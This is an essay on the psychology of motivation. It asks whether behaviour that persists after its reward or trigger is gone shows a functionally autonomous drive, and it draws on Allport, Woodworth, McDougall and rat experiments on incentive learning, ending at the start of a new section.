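# Why behaviour that persists after its reward or trigger is gone does not by itself show an internal drive

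## What does it mean for a behaviour to become its own motive?

In the psychology of motivation, functional autonomy means that an act or interest that began as a means to something else has become independent of the motive it grew from. The American psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that most adult motives are of this kind. His first example is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living and came to love the sea. The man is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need a seaman's wage, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, or more.

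Signing on to a ship was an instrumental act, meaning one that an agent performs because it has led to some outcome or because the agent expects it to. The goal is the outcome the agent is acting to get, here a living. Goals belong to agents, and an observer can guess them wrongly. An instigation is whatever prompts the act at the moment, which can be a bodily state such as hunger, an external stimulus such as a notice that a ship needs crew, or both.

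A drive is an internal state that energises behaviour and whose reduction is rewarding. Hunger is the standard example. A hungry animal is restless, and if pressing a lever brings food, it presses the lever more. This strengthening of a response by the reward that follows it is called reinforcement. Psychologists also use the word for the food that follows a bell and keeps a dog salivating at the sound. Extinction is the decline of a learned response when its reward, or the event the animal has learned to expect, no longer follows. The dog stops salivating at the bell unless food follows it at least sometimes.

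The banker's continued attraction to the sea is hard to explain in these terms. Allport supposed that the sea was at first only a stimulus the man associated with getting fed. If it were still only that, we would expect the attraction to weaken once he could feed himself without the sea.

### Allport's thesis and Woodworth's drives

Most theories of motivation in the 1930s traced every adult motive to a short list of original ones. Psychoanalysts attributed a vast range of interests to the sexual instinct. William McDougall, then the best-known defender of instincts in psychology, held that people act only from inborn tendencies, so the collector of bric-a-brac, the kindly philanthropist and the mother of a large family were all driven by the parental instinct. Allport thought such lists clearly failed, because they contradicted one another and because adults' goals are far more varied than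 any of the lists allows.

Allport held that every adult motive has a history, which runs back to instincts or, more likely, to the bodily tensions of infancy. But that history does not keep the motive going. The bond between the old motive and the new one is "historical, not functional", just as a tree comes from a seed but no longer feeds on it. Hunger explains how the sea came to matter to the sailor, but not why it still matters to him once he is a banker. Allport concluded that anyone who wants to understand a person's motives should study them as they are now. He thought psychoanalysis failed so often because it dug up the childhood origins of symptoms that no longer depended on them.

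The idea comes partly from the American experimental psychologist Robert Woodworth, whose *Dynamic Psychology* (1918) separated two questions about any performance. One can ask how a baseball pitcher aims, judges the distance and curves the ball, which is a question about mechanism. One can also ask why he is pitching at all, and why he tries harder against one batter than another, which is a question about drive. Woodworth thought a drive was itself a mechanism, one that has been aroused and is stimulating others. A nerve centre can stay active after its stimulus has ended, and while active it can excite or inhibit other centres. His example was a hunting dog that loses the trail. If only a succession of smells carried the dog along, it would stop hunting or follow the trail back. Instead it casts about for the scent, so something already active inside it, directed at the prey, must be producing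 the movements of search.

Woodworth then turned to human interests. A man goes into business for money, masters its problems, and then keeps working because the problems themselves interest him. People who set out to move a heavy stone for a practical reason soon treat the task as a contest with the stone. He refused to attribute such interests to general curiosity. A chess player plays because he is interested in chess specifically, and he acquired that interest by learning the game.

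Woodworth uses "drive" in a weaker sense than the one defined above. He means any active process that sets other processes going, such as hunger or a half-finished sentence. The stricter definition also requires that reducing the state be rewarding, which does not follow from one aroused mechanism exciting another. Someone could therefore accept everything Woodworth wrote about nerve centres and still doubt that the businessman's interest is a drive in the same sense as hunger.

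Allport's evidence for the general principle ranges very widely:

- everyday interests, such as the craftsman who cannot do a slipshod job although careful work now costs him money, or the mother who took up her child unwillingly and stands by him when he has become a criminal;
- the endless repetitions of infants, and tasks that people cannot bear to leave unfinished;
- animal experiments, among them rats that kept up a habit learned in hunger after they had eaten their fill;
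- bodily rhythms that outlast whatever set them;
- phobias, tics and other neurotic symptoms that survive the discovery of their origins;
- skills that someone learned for an outside reason and came to enjoy, and factory work that stayed at a faster pace after the incentive for speed had ended.

A love of music, a tic and a tidal rhythm have little in common except that each has continued after its original cause was gone. This does not show that they share an explanation, and McDougall's objection is directly relevant to whether they do.

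### McDougall's objection

McDougall asked why, if mechanisms turn into drives, habits and skills do not gain driving force as practice perfects them. Walking, speaking and dressing are among the best-practised skills anyone has, yet people walk to get somewhere, not because they are good at walking.

McDougall argued in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* that if Woodworth were right, someone who had learned to recite the alphabet would have acquired a tendency to recite it, and someone who could solve quadratic equations a tendency to solve them. An adult has an immense number of such capacities, and if each came with an urge to use it, it would be hard to see why only a handful are active at any one time. McDougall's explanation was that the capacities are only machinery, and which ones a person uses depends on his interest at the moment. A capacity can go unused for decades, as when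 a parent recites to a child nursery rhymes he has not repeated since his own childhood. McDougall also called motor habits "mere inert machinery" that needs impulses from the instincts to set it moving, in *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?*

McDougall could accept that the banker longs for the sea. He distinguished motor habits from sentiments, which are lasting attachments to an object, built up through experience. A sentiment incorporates one or more instincts, which give it a force that a motor habit lacks. Love of the sea could well be a sentiment in this sense. If so, the banker's longing is a real, learned motive, but it still depends on instinct.

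McDougall explained phobias in the same way. Take a person who panics at the sight of running water, at long intervals, over many years. McDougall thought this person had acquired a connection through which the sight of water excites the ordinary fear apparatus, and that it was absurd to suppose the phobia contains a complete apparatus of its own. So a learned reaction can be forceful and last for years, yet still be a new way of triggering an old motive. This is a serious alternative to functional autonomy, because the two accounts agree on most of what an observer would see. McDougall admitted that he could not prove that no capacity ever has driving power, but he held that the burden of proof lay with his opponents.

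Allport conceded that the objection counted against the formula "mechanisms may become drives", and he narrowed it. He replied that imperfect talents and habits still being formed have driving power, but perfected talents and automatic habits do not. A small child who is learning to walk or dress does it for its own sake. A novice driver is eager to master the car, but once driving becomes automatic, it only serves other purposes. Allport's reply rests on a general view of motives as unresolved tensions that press towards completion and subside when they reach it. On this view, lasting interests persist because they are never completed. A scholar always has another problem, and a craftsman's skill is never perfect. In a footnote, Allport allowed some exceptions, such as people who like walking or talking for its own sake.

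Woodworth had already made part of this correction. He limited his claim to mechanisms that work effectively without being "entirely automatic", and he explicitly excluded business that has become routine. He thought an activity had to offer some difficulty, and some prospect of overcoming it, to be interesting. The alphabet is therefore a weaker counterexample than McDougall supposed.

The reply deals with walking, but it weakens some of Allport's own evidence. Tics are among the most automatic behaviours. The factory hands' steady pace and the rats' well-learned habit look more like finished routines than skills still being learned. If automatic habits have no motive power, something else must explain why these behaviours persist, and they cannot count as cases of new motives.

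It is also unclear what counts as "unfinished". We can say before a driving lesson what would count as having learned. But Allport held that nobody ever finishes with art, science, religion or love, and on that reading every lasting interest is incomplete by nature. Without a separate sign of incompleteness, the reply explains persistence by a tension whose only evidence is the persistence. The reply also fits the banker rather badly, since it is not obvious what he left unfinished at sea.

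### From persistence to a drive

Many of the cases invite the same inference:

1. An agent first performed some act because of a certain motive.
2. That motive is gone.
3. The agent still performs the act.
4. Therefore the act now has a drive of its own.

The conclusion does not follow from the steps above it unless we add the premise that nothing else could be keeping the act going, and defending that premise requires knowing what else could. Step 2 is also hard to establish. The banker no longer needs the wage, but he may always have wanted more than that from the sea. Allport could not have settled this, because the sailor is an imagined example who "may" have come to love the sea in this way and is "perhaps" a banker now. Strictly, the case also does not show an act that persists, because the man has stopped sailing and what persists is his longing. It is natural to call a longing a motive,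 but hard for anyone else to check it.

Inferring an internal drive from persistent behaviour is appealing partly because people conflate three claims of very different strength: that the behaviour persists, that something internal sustains it, and that what sustains it is a motive.

Persistence is established by comparing behaviour before and after a change, but this comparison does not show where the cause lies. One of Allport's simplest examples is a baby who repeatedly throws down a spoon while a parent picks it up. He considered the act self-perpetuating because each throw stimulates the next. But the repetition also depends on the parent handing back the spoon.

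If something internal sustains an act, at least part of the cause is inside the agent. This can be true even when few people would say the agent has a motive for the act. Allport mentions a mollusc that burrows and reappears with the tide, and keeps up this rhythm for several days in a laboratory where there is no tide. Some internal process presumably keeps time, but that does not show that the mollusc is trying to achieve anything by burrowing.

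To have a motive, an agent must be after something. Allport, who objected that stimulus-based theories could not account for this, described an aroused motive as leading the agent to overcome obstacles, subordinate conflicting impulses and shut out irrelevant thoughts. Woodworth's dog, searching for the lost scent, fits part of that description, but an act can recur without fitting any of it. For a motive to be a drive in the strict sense, reducing it must also be rewarding. Functional autonomy further requires that the motive no longer depend on the one it grew out of, which McDougall denied.

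Suppose the banker charters a boat, gives up a profitable week to sail it in bad weather, and comes home content. This is good evidence that he has a motive for sailing, but it doesn't show that the motive is new, since he may be after something he always got from sailing, in addition to his pay.

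## When should an instrumental act be expected to stop?

Allport's banker only longs for the sea, so to have an act to explain, suppose he still signs on to a ship every spring. Whether this is surprising depends on when a man who sails only for the wage should stop. Three changes could give him reason to stop. The instigation can go away, as when he inherits a fortune and no longer needs a wage. A better act can become available, as when a firm ashore offers him the same money for easier work. Or the goal can go away, as when the shipping line goes bankrupt and pays nobody.

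A sailor who works only for the wage should stop sailing if he needs no money, if he can earn it more easily ashore, or if the ship cannot pay him. In each case, the wage gives him no reason to put up with months of bad food and night watches. If he sails anyway, that is evidence of a new motive only to the extent that we had good reason to expect him to stop without one.

### A rule for stopping

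On a standard philosophical account, an instrumental act comes from a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to bring it about. *Instrumental Action*, a lecture in the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, gives the example of someone who wants Zak's glass to be full, believes that pouring will fill it, and so intends to pour. If they lacked either the desire or the belief, they would have no reason to pour.

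This account leaves out how much the person wants the outcome, how likely the act is to work, what it costs and what else the person could do. Adding these gives a simple rule. An act continues as long as

*p* × *V* − *c* is greater than the same quantity for every alternative the agent knows of,

where *p* is the chance that the act achieves the goal, *V* is the value of the goal to the agent at present, and *c* is the cost of the act. Doing nothing is one of the alternatives, and it is normally worth zero.

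In an invented example, a hungry rat presses a lever for food. Each press has an 80% chance of producing food, the food has a value of 10 to the rat, and the effort of each press has a value of −2.

| What changes | Value of pressing | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | resting: 0 |
| The rat eats its fill, and *V* falls to 1 | 0.8 × 1 − 2 = −1.2 | resting: 0 |
| A chain appears that gives the same food every time for the same effort | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | pulling the chain: 1 × 10 − 2 = 8 |
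| The lever no longer gives food | 0 × 10 − 2 = −2 | resting: 0 |
| Food arrives just as often without pressing | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | resting: 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Feeding the rat removes the instigation, hunger, which lowers *V*. (Removing an external instigation usually lowers *p* instead. For example, once the notice asking for crew comes down, a sailor who asks for a berth is unlikely to get one.) The chain raises the value that pressing has to exceed, without changing the value of pressing itself. Disconnecting the lever removes the goal by reducing *p* to zero. Spoiling the food would also remove the goal, but by lowering *V*.

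The last row is less obvious. Food still follows pressing as often as before, and the rat still wants it, but the food is now just as likely to come if the rat doesn't press. Under the three conditions, resting has become a better act. An instrumental act should therefore continue only if it makes the reward more likely, even if the reward regularly follows it.

Experiments support treating *p* and *V* as separate terms. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (2013) describes a procedure called contingency degradation, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then also receives the food regardless of what it does. The animal becomes less likely to press. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter keeps the link between act and reward but makes the reward unwanted, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. Early in learning, animals then stop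 working for that reward, according to the review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). Once the act has become a habit, however, devaluation makes no difference and the rule no longer applies.

The rule also implies that a small drop in the value of the reward may not be enough to stop an act. If a small meal reduces the value of food from 10 to 4, pressing still has a net value of 1.2, and the rat should carry on. It should stop only when *V* falls below *c* divided by *p*, which here is 2.5. If *c* were 0.1 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.125, and the rat should go on pressing until it had almost no interest in food. We should therefore expect acts that take little effort to continue after most of the need for them has gone. Glancing at the letterbox takes so little effort that a faint hope of other post would be enough to explain why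 someone still does it long after an important letter has come. A season at sea is a much better test because it takes far more effort.

If an act became its own motive, the agent would get some value, *u*, from doing it, and under the rule the act would be worth *p* × *V* + *u* − *c*. If *u* is larger than *c*, the act can continue even when *p* or *V* is zero. But an observer sees only whether the agent acts, so a person who sails because *u* is large looks the same as one for whom *p* × *V* never fell.

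### How the expectation can fail

Suppose an act continues even though the observer believes that one of the conditions for stopping holds. If the agent has no drive for the act, and the act is not a habit, the observer's belief must be wrong in one of three ways.

The condition may never have been met. Perhaps the sailor has inherited a fortune but can't touch it for five years, or has gambling debts that would use it up. The firm ashore may require a certificate he doesn't have. In each case the observer saw a real event, such as a death or a job advertisement, and assumed it had the usual effect on the man's need or his options. Likewise, an experimenter who saw the rat eat its small meal might call it fed, although its hunger had not fallen far enough.

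The condition for stopping may be met without the agent noticing, so the rule has to use the agent's own estimates, which are what the agent acts on. *Instrumental Action* separates a goal, such as a full glass, from a goal-state, which is a state of the agent, such as the intention to fill the glass. If the shipping line goes bankrupt overnight, the sailor can no longer earn a wage from it, but he will still intend to, and his estimate of *p* will stay high, until he hears the news.

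Experiments on rats show that this can happen with an agent's own hunger as well as with *p*, a fact about the world. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) reports that rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry do not immediately press less when tested well fed. Rats that learned while well fed also do not immediately press more when they are hungry. They adjust only after eating the food in their new state.

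The same review describes a version with two rewards. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which brought food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Until then, they seem to have acted on the value they had learned when they were hungry. Psychologists call the learning that corrects this value incentive learning.

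In one of Allport's own cases, rats kept up a habit they had learned while hungry even after they had eaten their fill. This does not show that the habit no longer depended on food. In the later experiments, rats' lever pressing still depended on food, because it changed once they had learned what the food was worth to them when full. If pressing had become a motive in its own right, a meal should not have affected it.

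Finally, the observer may have changed something irrelevant to the real motive. If the sailor went to sea to get away from his family, neither a fortune nor a bankruptcy would keep him at home. The American psychologist Judson Brown, in his half of Young and Brown's encyclopedia article *Drives*, describes a man who works hard at the office. His boss praises him and gives him a raise, he buys a car, the car gets him a date, and the date frustrates a rival. Brown asks how anyone could decide which of these was the goal, and uses the difficulty to argue against speaking of drives for particular objects.

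The rule suggests a partial answer, which is to remove the outcomes and see when the man stops working hard. But removing them one at a time may not be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the praise is worth 3 to him, the raise is worth 4, both are certain, and the effort of the extra work subtracts 2. The work then has a net value of 1 without the raise and 2 without the praise, so he would stop only if both were removed together. An observer who tested each outcome separately would see him keep working hard both times and might conclude that he worked for neither.

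Brown also mentions theorists who argued that people who seem to want money for itself have learned to be anxious when they lack it, and that being paid relieves the anxiety. If this is right, a man might keep working for money after his material needs are met, because he was working to relieve his anxiety. An observer who considered only his material needs would wrongly conclude that the work no longer served its purpose.

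These errors call for different checks. The observer can look at the sailor's accounts to see whether he can spend the inheritance. To rule out ignorance, the observer has to tell the sailor about the bankruptcy, or let the rat eat the food while it is full. Neither check helps if the sailor went to sea to escape his family. In that case, the observer has to think of other motives and test them.

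### What persistence is worth as evidence

How much we can learn from an act's persistence depends on how often the act would persist without a drive. The numbers below are invented, but the reasoning is standard probability.

Suppose that in 1,000 cases someone's original motive for an act seems to be gone, and that in 200 of them the act has acquired a drive of its own. The prior probability of a drive, before we look at whether the act continues, is therefore 0.2. If people with such a drive carry on 95% of the time (a few stop because they find something they would rather do), the act continues in 190 of those 200 cases.

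Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a drive, and 190 of those 200 carry on with an act after its reward or trigger is gone. If nobody has checked the conditions for stopping, people without a drive may also carry on quite often, say with probability 0.7. Then 560 of the other 800 carry on, for a total of 750 people. Since 190 of the 750 have a drive, seeing the act persist raises the probability of a drive only from 0.20 to about 0.25. If careful checking lowers the 0.7 to 0.1, only 80 people without a drive carry on, and the probability of a drive rises to 190 out of 270, or about 0.70.

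The behaviour is the same in both calculations. What differs is how confident we can be that someone without a drive would have stopped.

The 0.7 chance that someone without a drive carries on might come from the three errors. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the condition was never met, a 0.3 chance that the agent has not registered it, and a 0.3 chance that the observer has misidentified the motive, and that these are independent. Someone without a drive stops only if none of them applies, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.29. They therefore carry on about 71% of the time.

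| What the observer has established | Chance of persisting without a drive | Probability of a drive, given persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| The condition was met | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| The condition was met, and the agent has registered it | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Both of these, and the chance of a wrong motive is down to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Confirming only that the sailor really is rich raises the figure from 0.25 to 0.32. This is the check people are most likely to make, because it is the easiest, but on these numbers it adds little. Most of the increase comes at the end, when the other explanations are already unlikely and the observer also deals with the possibility of a wrong motive.

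The answer also depends on the prior, on which Allport and McDougall would probably have disagreed. Allport might have started at 0.5 or higher, because he thought most adult motives were functionally autonomous, and McDougall at 0.05, because he put the burden of proof on his opponents. After the same careful checks, Allport would arrive at about 0.90 and McDougall at about 0.33, so they could agree about everything they saw the sailor do and still disagree about whether he had a drive to sail. Without the checks, they would be at 0.58 and 0.07, so neither would have learned much from his persistence.

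### Can a sceptic always invent a hidden instigation?

A defender of Allport could object that this makes drives impossible to establish. Nobody can list every possible motive, so when an act continues after its supposed motive is gone, a sceptic can always propose another. If the sailor does not sail for money, the sceptic can say he sails for company, and if he has company at home, that he sails to feel young.

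I think the objection works only against a sceptic who names a motive without saying what would make the act stop. If the sailor goes to sea for company, good company ashore should keep him at home, at least if he knows about it and it is easier to get than company at sea. If he has that company and still sails, the explanation has failed. A sceptic who then proposes another motive has to make another prediction, and each failure makes it more reasonable to doubt the next one.

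Psychologists faced a general form of this problem when they explained behaviour by something they could not see. In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Brown imagines that rats normally run faster in a brightly lit alley than in a dim one, but that three rats in alleys of different brightness all run at the same speed. A psychologist might suppose that the rats differ in some hidden "factor X", with a low level slowing down the rat in the bright alley and a high level speeding up the rat in the dim one. Explaining persistence by an internal drive has the same structure, because it proposes a hidden state to explain why a change that should have affected behaviour did not.

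Brown argued that such an explanation is circular if the behaviour is the only evidence for the hidden state. He compared it with explaining why sheep flock together by a herding instinct, when the only sign of the instinct is that they flock. He gave four ways to avoid the circle, each of which defines the hidden state by something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain:

- the animal's history, such as whether it last ate 4, 24 or 48 hours ago;
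- its behaviour in a different situation, such as how much it moves about in an activity cage;
- its bodily condition, such as its blood sugar;
- the stimuli acting on it, such as the strength of a puff of air to the eye in an experiment on conditioned blinking.

A sceptic who suggests that a supposedly full rat presses because it is still hungry could use any of the first three. This would show that the rat is hungry, but not that hunger makes it press, so the sceptic still needs the prediction about stopping. If hunger is the reason, a larger meal should end the pressing, provided the rat has learned what the food is worth when it is full.

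Clinicians already test rival explanations in this way. In a functional analysis, they vary the consequences of a problem behaviour across short sessions and compare how often it occurs. *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent* (2025) reports one for Gerard, who injured himself and restrained his own arms. The researchers first observed him with minimal interaction to see whether he would injure himself when nobody responded. He did so in only two sessions, and at higher levels when his uncuffed arm was not pinned under his body. They provisionally concluded that the behaviour was automatically reinforced, meaning that it produced its own reinforcement.

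Although Gerard's self-injury seemed to need nothing from outside, the researchers went on to test whether attention, access to preferred things or escape from demands made it worse. He injured himself most in the escape sessions, which suggested that escape was a second reason for the behaviour, though the researchers could not fully settle how to interpret the increase. The hidden instigation was a specific proposal that could have failed, as the proposals about attention and preferred things apparently did, so it was not just an excuse for refusing to accept the first explanation.

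Brown's requirement also applies to drives. If the only evidence that the sailor has a drive to sail is that he keeps sailing, the drive explains no more than the herding instinct does. Brown added that calling factor X a "drive" contributes nothing unless the word already has a definite meaning. So Allport's defender has to find evidence of the drive other than the sailing, just as the sceptic has to say what would stop the sailor. Positive tests for a drive are meant to provide that evidence.

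## How can an act go on when its trigger seems to be gone?

Bodily needs and irritations seem the easiest triggers to remove. An experimenter can feed a hungry rat or wait for a sore to heal, and if the rat was acting only to relieve hunger or soreness, it should then stop. Some of Allport's evidence comes from animals that continued. In each case, we need to know whether the experimenter removed the trigger itself or only something that usually accompanies it.

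### Scratching after the irritation has healed

The psychologist W. C. Olson coated rats' ears with collodion, a syrupy liquid that dries to a film. According to Allport, the rats tried to remove it and clean their ears. Olson applied a second coat four days later, and from then on the rats made significantly more cleaning movements than control animals. A month into the experiment they were still making a great many, although Olson could no longer find any trace of irritation under a microscope. Allport counted this as functional autonomy in a lower animal, but admitted that the experiment did not show whether the habit was permanent.

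A microscope shows the condition of the skin, but a rat presumably scratches because of a sensation. People often itch in places where a doctor can see nothing wrong, and rats could too if their nerves stayed sensitive after the skin healed. The irritation could also come and go. Each bout of scratching might make the ear tingle for a minute, which could provoke the next bout and leave nothing to see by the time anyone looked. These possibilities are more worrying given the rule for stopping, because scratching takes so little effort that even a faint itch would justify it.

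Something other than the ears could also have prompted the movements. The rats had spent days in the cage with irritated ears, and the sight or smell of the cage might have come to trigger cleaning. The experimenter's hands might have done the same, if being picked up regularly came just before the collodion. Allport does not say whether Olson handled the control rats in the same way or painted their ears with something harmless. If he did neither, the extra movements might partly be a reaction to handling.

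Olson could have numbed the rats' ears with a local anaesthetic. If the rats had kept cleaning them, an itch could not have been the reason. Stopping would have been harder to interpret, because numbing the ears would also remove any pleasure in scratching them. He could also have moved the rats to an unfamiliar cage with an unfamiliar handler. If they had kept cleaning numb ears there, that would be good evidence that something internal sustained the movements, but the cause could still be an automatic motor routine, like a tic, rather than a desire for clean ears.

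### Rats that keep working after a meal

Allport claims that rats kept up a habit after eating their fill, and cites "Dodgson", a misspelling of John Dodson. In *Relative Values of Reward and Punishment in Habit Formation* (1917), Dodson taught rats to choose the lighter of two compartments and rewarded them with corn flakes soaked in cream. The rats had gone without food for 24, 31, 41 or 48 hours. He does not appear to have tested any of them after a full meal, so his experiment gives Allport's claim little support.

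Dodson's results also show that a severe need can look like no need at all. The rats that had gone 48 hours without food did not rush to it or eat it eagerly, and they learned more slowly than the rats that had gone 41 hours. Dodson thought that anyone who did not know their history would have concluded that they were not hungry. Only their hunched posture, which they largely lost after eating, suggested otherwise. He compared them with the physiologist Carlson, who fasted for five days and became almost indifferent to food towards the end, although he still felt hungry.

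Later experimenters tested rats after a full meal and found that Allport's claim is true under certain conditions. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes how Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of the rats had already eaten these pellets when they were not hungry. After training, Balleine gave some rats free access to food, kept the others hungry, and let them all press a lever that no longer produced pellets. The fed rats that had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach pressed as often as the hungry rats, while the fed rats that had done so pressed less. Of the fed rats, only the ones that pressed less had had the chance for incentive learning, because a rat that eats a meal of other food loses its hunger but learns nothing about the pellets.

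The lever has to be disconnected during the test because a rat that earned pellets could learn their new value on the spot. The lever still worked in the test reported in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024). Eight rats pressed for pellets, spent half an hour with pellets, ordinary chow or no food, and then pressed for pellets again. They pressed less after filling up on either food, and about as much as before when they had been given none. From this experiment alone, someone might conclude that a meal reduces pressing directly.

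Lopez and colleagues repeated Balleine's design with thirst. Over six days, 32 rats alternated between days with free access to water and days when they had gone 22.5 hours without it. Half drank a flavoured sugar or starch solution on their thirsty days, and the other half drank it on their days with free water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for small amounts of the same solution. After the last training session, half of each group got free access to water again. The next day, the rats had 30 minutes with a lever that produced nothing, and later another 30 minutes in which it worked.

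The table shows how much each group of eight rats pressed, as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

| State in which the rats first drank the solution | State during the tests | Lever disconnected | Lever working again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |

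When the lever was disconnected, only the rats in the last row pressed reliably less than the rest. They were not thirsty, and they had learned by drinking the solution in that state what it was worth to them then. The rats in the third row were not thirsty either, but they had only ever drunk the solution while thirsty, and they pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats. The groups were so small that this difference from the thirsty rats could easily be due to chance, so the figure of 107% does not show that a drink of water made them keener. Once the lever worked again and they could taste the solution, their percentage fell to 77%, and the two groups that were not thirsty pressed less than the two that were. That difference was statistically reliable in the percentages but not in the raw rate of pressing.

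To test whether the rats in the last row had simply learned to find the whole chamber less exciting when they were not thirsty, Lopez and colleagues taught another 36 rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another. Each rat had previously drunk one of the solutions while thirsty and the other when it had plenty of water. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the act that had earned the solution they had already drunk in that state. Both acts took place in the same chamber, so the rats were acting on what they had learned about each drink, and a general loss of interest in the chamber cannot explain the difference.

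The same applies when a need grows. Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, taught mice to work for a sugar solution after 2 hours without food, then made them hungrier by withholding food for 16 hours. The mice worked harder in an unrewarded test only if they had tasted the sugar while hungrier. Tasting it outside the training chamber was sufficient, but returning to the chamber without sugar was not.

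Hungrier mice licked more as soon as they received the sugar, whereas their lever pressing did not respond to hunger straight away. When Baltz and colleagues reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the mice still licked according to how hungry they were, but their later lever pressing did not reflect the sugar's new value. Hunger therefore seems to affect eating and drinking directly, but to affect how hard an animal works for food through the food's remembered value. A full animal could eat little and still work for food as if it were hungry.

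Even the link between hunger and eating partly depends on experience. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes young rats that ate far too little after first going without food, and learned over later occasions to eat more. Rat pups that were short of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while hungry. So we should not expect an act to start and stop with the need it serves, even when it serves nothing else.

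How much experience an animal needs is less clear. Rats that have eaten a food many times while hungry may go on working for it after a brief taste on a full stomach, and slow down only after eating more of it in that state. An experimenter who stopped after the brief taste could wrongly conclude that the rats no longer cared about the outcome. Some rats do stop caring about it, because the act has become a habit. The American psychologist Robert Rescorla also questioned whether animals always need to taste a reward again before they act on a change in its value.

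### When the surroundings take over from the need

A different explanation is that the rat's surroundings now prompt what hunger used to prompt. Paul Thomas Young describes two versions of this idea in his half of the article by Young and Brown. The psychologist John Dashiell suggested that an external stimulus that often occurs with the internal stimuli of a drive becomes a substitute for them and tends to produce the same responses. Edward Anderson argued that internal drives control behaviour early in learning and that the environment gradually takes over, a process he called the externalization of drive.

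A rat in a new maze moves about because it is hungry, and finds the food by exploring. If it only ever runs the maze when hungry, it feels hunger pangs each time it sees the maze. After enough runs, the sight of the maze may be enough to start it running, whether or not it has eaten. An observer who then feeds the rat and puts it back in front of the maze has removed the hunger but not the maze, which now triggers the run.

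The phrase "externalization of drive" leaves open what the maze does to the rat. It might make the rat run without making it hungry, in which case the rat should reach the food and leave it. Or it might arouse something like hunger, in which case the rat should also eat, even if it has just refused the same food in its home cage. The second result would mean that the surroundings had become a new way of arousing an old motive, as McDougall thought happened in phobias. In neither case would running have become a motive of its own. (A maze that announces food may also make the rat expect some, which can keep it running for yet another reason.)

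Externalization and incentive learning both predict that a fed rat will keep running at first, so the first test after a meal cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ once the rat has eaten the food on a full stomach. It should then slow down if it was running because it still valued the food, but carry on until someone changes the maze if the maze itself triggers the running. The experiments on thirsty rats favour incentive learning, because the lever and the chamber stayed the same while the rats' experience of the drink determined how much they pressed. But those rats had only a few training sessions, and Anderson's claim was about what happens as learning progresses, so the results do not refute him.

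Allport knew of a similar explanation, which he called cross-conditioning. Its supporters gave the example of an angler who has usually fished in sun and a light wind, so that the same weather in the city makes him want to fish. Allport accepted that this might happen but thought it trivial, because it made people's interests depend on whatever stimuli they happened to meet. A keen angler is interested in fishing even without that weather. He reads about rivers in January and notices a tackle shop that other people walk past.

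This is a good reply about anglers, because someone who seeks out the stimuli for an interest is doing more than reacting to them. It is much weaker for Olson's rats, which as far as we know did not look for occasions to clean their ears. Allport used the same principle to explain both, but the animal cases lack the evidence of seeking that rules out the weather as an explanation of a lifelong interest.

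### Rhythms that outlast their cause

Sometimes an act continues because of something internal that nobody would call a motive. The American researcher Curt Richter studied rats whose activity followed their feeding times. Allport reports that they were most active just before a meal and midway between meals, and that they kept to this pattern even when starved. The rats were still hungry, which may well explain their restlessness but not its timing. Hunger that only grew would give a rat no reason to become active, settle down and become active again on the schedule of meals that no longer came.

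The same question about timing applies to Allport's mollusc, which burrowed on the tide's schedule when no tide was present, and to nocturnal animals that keep their usual hours in a laboratory. The nocturnal animals were kept in constant light, humidity and temperature, which removes the most obvious outside signals but not all of them. An animal in constant light may still hear the staff arrive every morning.

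Biologists now attribute many of these rhythms to internal clocks, which run without outside signals but are normally synchronized with the outside world by daylight, meals or tides. In constant conditions, an animal's daily cycle usually runs slightly shorter or longer than 24 hours, so after some weeks a nocturnal animal may be active at noon. This drift is one sign of an internal clock, because a rhythm set by the arrival of the staff would stay at 24 hours.

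Allport was therefore right that a rhythm can continue without the events that normally accompany it, but he was probably wrong to treat Richter's rhythm as simply acquired from feeding. Regular meals can set the timing of a clock that the animal already has. The rhythm is thus a poor example of functional autonomy, in which a means is supposed to become an end. Being active at a certain hour may have helped the rat to get food, but the rhythm did not start as a means of getting it.

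Covering the sand so that the mollusc cannot burrow at its usual time would test whether it has a goal. If it does nothing until its next scheduled time, a clock that triggers digging is enough to explain the behaviour. If it searches for uncovered sand and digs there, it behaves more as though it needs to be buried. We cannot distinguish these cases by the regular timing, which would be the same in both.

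Clocks and motives can also occur together. Allport quotes an inmate who had gone months without alcohol in confinement and still craved it every three weeks, for several days at a time, with drooling, cramps and shaking. Allport thought such rhythms were partly acquired, but accepted that there was also a physical craving. The inmate badly wanted a drink and would presumably have had one if he could, which is evidence of a motive. The three-week interval adds nothing to that evidence. The case also doesn't show a new motive replacing an old one, because confinement had taken away the alcohol but not his desire for it.

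## How do cues that announce a reward or a danger keep an act going?

An anticipatory cue is a stimulus that has regularly preceded a reward or a danger and now arouses a response to it in advance. Examples are a maze in which a rat has often found food and a buzzer that used to sound just before a shock. The buzzer remains when the shock is switched off, so it may still be triggering an act that seems to have lost its trigger.

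### From eating food to expecting it

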